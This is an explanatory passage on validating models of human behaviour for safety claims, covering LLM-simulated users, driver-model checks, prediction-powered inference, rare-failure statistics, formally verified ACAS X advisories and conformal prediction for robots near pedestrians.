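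A simulated person can reach the same outcome as a real one through different steps. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a language model play each of them and repeat the tasks. These simulated twins took about as many turns as the people and usually agreed with them on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect). But the twins' sequences of actions barely overlapped with the people's, and only about 2% chose the same product. The 0.9 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people bought something, because if 82% did, twins that always bought would score 0.9 too. The twins might be good enough for testing whether Rufus helps people complete a purchase, but probably not for testing whether it steers them towards unsafe products.

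A close match on individual answers can also lead to a wrong conclusion. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model gave the human answer in 90% of cases. A regression on the model's answers was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researchers are studying. If simulated patients slightly overstate their recovery with a new chatbot and slightly understate it with the old one, the errors can average out to zero, but the new chatbot will still look better than it is.

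Researchers who compare conclusions need to include cases where the right answer is "no". Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues, who had language models repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human result was not significant. A single model with both rates would produce a significant effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one. A fair check of a safety simulation should likewise include some systems that fail with people, to see whether they also fail in the simulation.

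No human model will match people in every respect. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue that a model should be most accurate about the behavior that most affects whether the interaction succeeds. A model of the driver ahead can probably ignore how that driver divides their attention. But if the modelled driver never reacts late or brakes too hard, following them is safer than following a real person, and an automated car that relies on the model may not drive defensively enough. Markkula and Dogar suggest removing features from a human model to see which ones change the outcome. A model learned from data doesn't by itself show which features matter, however well it predicts.

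### A driver model that crashed

Some automated cars plan their movements by predicting how nearby drivers will respond. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, propose three steps for checking the driver model inside such a car:

1. Choose recordings of natural driving, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge, and extract every case of one kind of situation, such as a lane change.
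2. Check whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the real driver.
3. Where it does, check how it carries out the manoeuvre, including how close it comes to other cars.

They check the manoeuvre separately because a single measure of error can miss a crash. A predicted path may stay close to the real one on average and still run into a car in the next lane.

They tried the procedure on a model from an earlier design for an automated car. The model uses reward inference to estimate how much a driver cares about speed, keeping to a lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The researchers took 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. The inference failed to produce a result for 41% of them. For each of the other 3,279, the researchers put the modelled driver in the same situation it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of where the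 surrounding cars would go.

| What the modelled driver did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even when the modelled driver changed lanes, it was on average only about 2.1 seconds from hitting the car ahead as it crossed the line, compared with 5.3 seconds for real drivers (converted from the average inverse times).

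Many of the collisions came from how the model represented danger. It surrounded every car with a zone of fixed size and penalised the driver for entering it. Real drivers sometimes moved into this zone to join a crowded lane, and the program could fit that behaviour only by assigning them a low penalty for collisions. The penalty was so low that the modelled driver stayed in its lane and drove into the car ahead. More recordings would not have solved this, because the error was in how the zone was defined.

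The model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, and might do better if it planned further. The study also didn't connect it to a car's controller, so it could not show which errors would be dangerous. If a model wrongly predicts that nearby drivers will be aggressive, the controller may just be too cautious, but if it wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane, the controller may accelerate into that driver's path. Siebinga and colleagues accept that a poor model can be good enough if the controller remains safe despite the model's errors. Olleja and colleagues got closer to a safety conclusion with the Regulation 157 drivers, because they checked which crashes each modelled driver would have avoided.

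### From ordinary situations to rare ones

Recordings of everyday driving contain few emergencies, so a human model that fits them may be wrong in the situations a safety claim is about. Londner and Moss suspected that their pilot model had this problem in head-on encounters.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how well language models handle unfamiliar cases. They reworded 30 short moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, changing a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

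| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

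The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments, did no better (0.61) than the general-purpose model it was built from (0.64).

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because people rated every original scenario either above 2 or below −1.9, so a model could get a very high correlation just by sorting the scenarios into good and bad. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably respond to more of the changes. But a developer who had seen only the 0.97 would have had no reason to expect the 0.46, and a newer model's score on familiar scenarios wouldn't show how well it handles changed ones either.

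Familiar material is a particular problem with language models, because a model may have seen the test and its human results during training. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people found only one that used novel scenarios. They describe a better approach by Manning and Horton, who defined a complete set of scenarios by varying the settings of a game, then drew a random sample for people to play. Manning and Horton used part of the sample to choose the prompts and the rest to measure accuracy, so the measured accuracy holds for the whole set, within a margin of error. For a safety claim, the set would have to include emergencies, and people would have to face some of them, for example in a driving simulator.

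### Correcting simulated results with a few human ones

A biased simulation can still be useful if researchers measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. With simulated users, it works like this:

1. Run all N tasks with simulated users and average the results.
2. Choose n of the tasks at random and have people do them too.
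3. For each of these paired tasks, subtract the simulated result from the human one, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the simulated average from the first step.

If f is the simulated result on a task and Y the human one, the corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

with the first sum over all tasks and the second over the paired ones.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of all simulated tasks. On 100 paired tasks, it succeeds on 78% with simulated users and 64% with people. The corrected estimate is 77 + (64 − 78) = 63%. If both simulated success rates were 10 points higher, the corrected estimate would still be 63%.

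The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s²/n + s_f²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and s_f that of the simulated results. If s is 0.5 and N is very large, the margin is 1.96 × 0.5 / 10, or about 10 points.

The developer could also have ignored the simulation. The 100 human results alone give 64% with a margin of 9.4 points, so the correction has made the estimate slightly less precise. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the simulation a weight, λ, based on how well it predicts the human results:

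64 − λ × (78 − 77)

At λ = 0 the simulation has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best λ in this example is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 63.6% with a margin of 8.7 points. With the best λ and unlimited simulated runs, testing n people gives the same precision as testing n / (1 − r²) people without the simulation, where r is the correlation between simulated and human results on the same tasks.

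| Correlation r | Number of people that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.38 (the example) | 117 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Gains have been small, near the top of this table, when the simulated subjects were people. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. Another, on social surveys, found gains of up to 14%. One reason is that people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well anything can predict them. By contrast, *Sim2Val* (2025) reports that 138 real driving episodes at intersections, paired with simulated versions, were as informative as 807 real ones alone. The correlation there was 0.995, but the simulator was reconstructing recorded scenes, which is much easier than predicting what a stranger will say.

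With few human results, even the weighted version can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate the weight from those same results. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 for 20 people and 0.10 for 100. The paper also finds that using the same people to set the weight and to estimate the result tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this, but raises the required correlation.

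### When the paired cases are not a random sample

The correction assumes the paired tasks are representative of all the tasks. Suppose a simulation overstates success by 5 points on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average error is 15 points. But if researchers save money by giving people 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, they will measure an average error of 9. The corrected estimate will then be 6 points too high, and the margin of error won't account for this bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which applies the method to robots, avoids this by choosing the real trials uniformly at random from the simulated ones. Researchers can also test more hard tasks, provided they know how much more often they chose them and reweight the results.

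The participants matter as much as the tasks. If paid volunteers are more patient than real customers, the method will accurately estimate how well the agent does with the volunteers, but that estimate may not hold for customers.

Some researchers use the results so far to choose each new case, which can save effort but breaks the usual assumption that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation don't allow this, and develops a version for ranking language models that does. A developer also has to measure the difference again after retraining the agent.

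### When failures are rare

A modest number of people is enough to estimate an average such as a 63% success rate, but serious harms are usually much rarer, so estimating their rate takes more people. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 human sessions therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

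| Failure rate to rule out | Human sessions needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A single failure in the 300 sessions would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If 60 of the 300 participants are elderly, the limit for elderly people is 5%. A count of zero means little if nobody looked carefully, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were.

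The paired correction does not remove this limit. Suppose a million simulated sessions contain 10 failures, a rate of 0.001%, and 300 paired sessions contain none with either simulated or real users. Every paired difference is zero, so the formula leaves the estimate at 0.001% with almost no margin of error. But the human sessions are compatible with a rate of nearly 1%, about a thousand times higher. The formula fails here because its normal approximation needs enough failures in the sample to estimate how much the differences vary.

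Developers can learn more from the same number of people by testing them in the dangerous situation. If a situation arises in one session in 1,000, and 300 people go through it without a failure, the failure rate in that situation is below about 1%. The situation then causes fewer than about one failure per 100,000 sessions, a limit that would otherwise take 300,000 sessions to establish. For this to work, developers need a reliable estimate of how often the situation arises, and they need to stage it more realistically than Boeing did in its simulator tests of MCAS.

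## Guarantees that cover a range of human behaviour

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a great many people. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving that a system is safe for every behaviour in a stated set, instead of for one simulated person. If B is the set, the claim becomes

S ∥ h ⊨ P for every h in B

A guarantee proved for every behaviour in a set B holds for any real person whose behaviour lies in B. For example, a crossing signal could allow for anyone who sets off at once and walks at 0.5 metres per second or faster. On a road 5 metres wide, the light would have to stay green for 10 seconds, instead of the 4.2 seconds needed at an average speed of 1.2 metres per second. The engineers would need only a lower limit on walking speed rather than the average, but drivers would wait longer.

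A safety proof that covers a range of human behaviour also covers any narrower range within it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses this to change part of a model without redoing its whole safety proof. Engineers who proved a system safe for human delays of up to 5 seconds can keep that proof if people turn out to take at most 4 seconds, but they need a new one if some people take 6.

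### Pilots with a range of delays

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its advisories from a large precomputed table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved in which situations each advisory is safe. They gave the pilot limits instead of a fixed response:

- For up to δ seconds after the advisory, the pilot may do anything within an acceleration limit, including accelerating the wrong way.
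- After that, the pilot accelerates in the advised direction at a rate of at least a until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

The proof treats δ and a as symbols, so it holds for any values. Usually δ is 5 seconds and a is a quarter of g, as in the standard pilot model for TCAS.

Checking the lowest path that the limits allow covers every permitted response to a climb advisory, because all other permitted paths lie above it. If the other aircraft always stays more than 100 feet below this path or more than 500 feet to the side, no permitted response can lead to a near mid-air collision.

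The lowest path can be far from what a typical pilot would do. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If vertical acceleration before compliance is limited to g/2, the worst permitted pilot accelerates downward at that limit for 5 seconds and then pulls up at g/4. The aircraft drops to about 600 feet below its starting altitude and returns to it about 41 seconds after the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues accept that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

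They then compared their conditions with an actual version of ACAS X, at the 648 billion combinations of circumstances for which its table stores scores. They allowed for a second advisory that corrects the first, because ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction. This required an upper limit on the pilot's response as well, since a pilot who climbs too hard may be unable to reverse in time. In some situations, no available advisory met the proved conditions:

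| Time until the pilot follows the first and second advisory | Almost no free acceleration | Free acceleration up to g/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 seconds | 11.03 billion | 11.03 billion |
| 5 and 7 seconds | 11.64 billion | 14.23 billion |

Allowing for slower and less predictable pilots left about 3.2 billion more situations without a guarantee. Not all of them are dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The counts also weight rare and common situations equally.

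The comparison also exposed a flaw that affects even pilots who obey at once. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They would have passed about 560 feet apart vertically after 20 seconds. ACAS X issued an advisory not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off in the path of the descending aircraft, and only a later advisory could have prevented a near collision. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

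The check covered only the stored combinations, not the values that ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed perfect sensors. The proofs also assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.

The assumption that pilots eventually comply is a more serious problem. The guarantee covers pilots who respond late, but not those who never comply, and in radar recordings pilots followed only 56% of climb and descend advisories. Making the allowed delay, δ, longer than the whole encounter would extend the guarantee to the remaining pilots. But an advisory would then count as safe only if the aircraft would miss each other whatever the pilot did, so there would be little point in issuing it.

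### Both pilots as players in a game

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models an encounter as a two-player game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre too. Its pilot may accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c, and may change that acceleration at any time. In a separate model, the other pilot can vary how fast the aircraft approach each other, but cannot turn round and chase the first aircraft.

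ACAS X tracks the other aircraft's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the first pilot needs a response that works without this information. In the proof, the pilot accelerates at a + c, where a is the usual minimum and c is the other aircraft's assumed maximum acceleration. If a and c are both g/4, the pilot has to accelerate at g/2. At only g/4, the aircraft would gain no separation from one below it that was accelerating upwards at the same rate. The first aircraft must therefore be able to accelerate harder than the other is assumed to.

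The two sets of proofs make different claims about the pilot who receives the advisory:

| | Pilot who receives the advisory | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | Every response within the limits is safe | Flies straight |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | At least one response is safe | Makes any manoeuvre within the limits |

The game proofs cover more behaviour by the other pilot, but they show only that the first pilot has a way to avoid a collision. A pilot who complies at the standard acceleration of g/4 may not be flying the manoeuvre that avoids it. The game models also leave out the reaction delay that the earlier proofs allowed for. The game proofs are therefore good evidence that a pilot who receives an advisory can still avoid a collision, but weaker evidence that real pilots will do so.

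### When the set is too large

Robots that work near pedestrians have a similar difficulty. A person who can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction may be anywhere within 6 metres after 3 seconds, an area of about 113 square metres. A robot that has to avoid this whole disc cannot pass the person in a corridor. If it is closer than 6 metres and no faster than the person, it may have no acceptable plan, because even if it stands still, the person could walk into it.

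Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe this as a conflict between safety and liveness, the robot's ability to get anything done. Their method predicts a narrow region where a person might move while the person behaves as expected, and widens it when the person stops doing so.

They use the Boltzmann model again, with a goal such as walking straight to a door. But they treat b as a measure of how well the model fits the person at the moment, not of how reliably the person chooses. A high b gives a narrow prediction along the direct route, while a low b spreads it over many directions. The robot considers about ten values of b and updates their probabilities after every step the person takes.

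In a simplified case with two values, the person takes the direct route with probability 0.9 under the high value, and each of the seven other directions has a probability of about 0.014. Under the low value, all eight directions have a probability of 0.125, so a sideways step is 8.75 times as likely as under the high value. If the robot starts by giving each value a probability of 50%, one sideways step lowers the probability of the high value to about 10%. If it starts 99% sure of the high value, it takes three such steps to lower that probability to about 13%. The method of Fisac and colleagues gradually discounts old observations, which speeds up these changes.

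The robot then rejects any point on its planned path where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1%, and keeps replanning as the prediction changes.

The researchers tested this with 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated four-rotor drone. In one set of walks, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with a fixed high or low b came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination that the robot's model didn't include, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds sooner.

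The safety guarantee assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, which was true of the recorded walkers because they couldn't react. It also assumes that some value of b describes the person well. Even the widest prediction assumed a walking speed of about 1 metre per second, so it did not allow for someone running.

The risk calculation is also optimistic, because the robot uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the whole path. If the probability is 1% at each of ten moments, the true risk could be as high as 10%, but the estimate would still be 1%. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this, which seems plausible when the danger builds up slowly. Replanning helps less when a person changes direction right next to the robot, because the prediction widens only after the person has moved.

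### Regions based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from recorded prediction errors, without a model of why people depart from the prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe how engineers use it to plan a robot's movements. With 99 recordings and a target of 95%, it goes as follows:

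1. A program predicts the path that a person will take. Any prediction method will do.
2. The engineers compare its predictions with 99 recorded walks that they did not use to build it. The error for each walk is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
3. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest. In general, for N recordings and a target of 1 − α, they take number (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
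4. They draw a circle with this radius around each predicted position of a new person.
5. The robot plans a path that stays outside the circle at every moment.

If the new walk comes from the same source as the 99 recorded ones, so that all 100 are interchangeable, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 95% chance that its rank is 95 or lower, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. Ties can only raise this probability.

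The guarantee holds even if the prediction is poor. A program with large prediction errors gets a large circle, so the robot becomes more cautious instead of less safe. This is an advantage over using a simulated pedestrian.

However, the 95% is an average over people and over possible sets of recordings. With one set of 99, the true coverage could easily be 92% or 98%. The uncovered 5% could also be mostly one group, such as children. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 recordings, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest recorded error.

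### When people react to the robot

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee if the robot's new plan changes how people move. Suppose engineers recorded people while a car passed 3 metres away, and the 95th-percentile prediction error was 0.5 metres. The car therefore draws a circle of that radius around each person's predicted position and plans to pass much closer. People now step aside by 0.7 metres, so they all leave their circles, even though the engineers calculated the radius correctly. Recording people again under the new plan would give a larger circle, but the car would then change its plan and people would react to that too.

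Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by changing the plan gradually. They assume a limit on how strongly people respond to a change in the robot's plan, and another on how much the plan changes with the circle's radius. If k is the product of these two limits, changing the radius by 1 metre changes people's paths by at most k metres.

Suppose k is 0.5, the current radius is 2 metres, and the recorded errors support a radius of 0.8. Going straight to 0.8 would change the radius by 1.2 metres, so people's paths could change by 0.6 and their errors could reach 1.4. A radius of 1.2 is safe, because it changes by only 0.8, which can add at most 0.4 to the errors, and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The engineers then make new recordings with this radius and repeat the calculation. For a new radius r′, an old radius r and a recorded error q that is no larger than r, the rule is

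r′ = (q + k × r) / (1 + k)

They tested it on a simulated car and pedestrian with a target of 90% and 1,000 runs per round. The program that predicted the pedestrian's path deliberately ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. These are the results for three approaches:

| Approach | How often the pedestrian stayed in the predicted region |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once and keep the same radius | Fell to nearly 0% |
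| Recalibrate each round without allowing for reactions | Nearly 0% in early rounds, then recovered |
| Recalibrate and allow for reactions | Stayed at or above the target |

This pedestrian left the predicted region but moved away from the car. In a second simulation, with several quadcopters, none of the approaches led to a collision. The experiments therefore show that the usual guarantee can fail completely, but they don't show that such failures lead to accidents.

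The corrected guarantee depends on k, which is itself an assumption about people, and on a starting radius that the engineers already know to be safe. A limit like k suits people who shift their path slightly when a car comes slightly closer. It is less suitable when people choose between crossing and waiting, because a small change in the car's speed can make someone wait instead of cross, which changes their position by several metres. Engineers can estimate k from data, but the estimate may miss such cases. The tests did not involve real pedestrians.

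Other work from 2025 also alternates between planning and calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) models how the robot's behaviour changes the behaviour of people around it and gives conditions under which the process converges. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a method that recalibrates while the robot is moving, using simulated people who react to the robot's latest plan. Using simulated people avoids an impractical amount of recording, but the radius then depends on how realistically they react. If they step aside more predictably than real people do, the radius will be too small.

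### Monitoring the assumption in operation

Each of these guarantees depends on people staying within a stated set, and a system can partly check this while it runs. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, b already works as a monitor because it falls when a person stops fitting the model. With conformal prediction, a robot can count how often people leave the region. If the coverage is 95%, the chance that 5 or more of 20 people leave the region is about 0.3%, so such a count would be strong evidence that the calibration no longer applies.

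The same count cannot confirm a limit that people very rarely exceed. If a proof assumes that fewer than one pedestrian in a million moves faster than 2 metres per second, years may pass before the robot meets the first exception. The robot then has to recognise that person's speed in time to respond.

ACAS X monitors the pilot to some extent. The scores in its table depend on the previous advisory and on whether the pilot was acting on it, so the system can choose a different advisory for a pilot who isn't responding. In one of the game models by Cleaveland and colleagues, the pilot can assume a lower limit on the other aircraft's acceleration than the worst case, rather than plan for an extreme manoeuvre in every encounter. If the other aircraft exceeds this limit, the pilot can detect it and change strategy. But the proof for that model uses the worst-case limit from the start, and in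 practice ACAS X would have to infer the acceleration from changes in speed, which takes time.

Detection is useful only while a safe response still exists. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* sorts situations by how much time is left:

- Safeable: the aircraft can still avoid the other one at the next step, whatever it does now.
- Critical: it can do so only if it takes the right action now.
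- Unsafe: it can no longer be certain of avoiding the other aircraft.
- Fail: a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

A monitor therefore has to raise the alarm in a safeable or critical situation, and the system needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed.

A slow ground robot can stop as its fallback. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes one second and 0.5 metres to brake. In that second, someone walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres. If the robot begins to brake whenever anyone comes within 2.5 metres, it will have stopped before they can reach it. If its sensors and software take half a second to detect them, the distance grows to 4 metres. This rule is far less restrictive than avoiding the whole 6-metre disc, because it allows a person to walk into a stationary robot. It relies on a limit on how fast people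 move, but doesn't require predicting where they are going. It doesn't work where a stopped robot is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

Handing control to a person is a weaker fallback because it replaces one assumption about people with another. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its operator to take over.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and ACAS X's only fallback is normally another instruction to the same pilot. Jeannin and colleagues found situations in which this would come too late. In one, two descending aircraft were 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and the first was descending at 2,000 feet per minute. ACAS X issued an advisory for its pilot to maintain the descent. The researchers allowed 5 seconds for the pilot to follow this advisory and 7 to follow a second one. By then, neither the strongest instruction to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute,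 nor a reversal to a climb could prevent a near collision. If the first advisory had been to climb, a stronger climb advisory could still have kept the aircraft apart.
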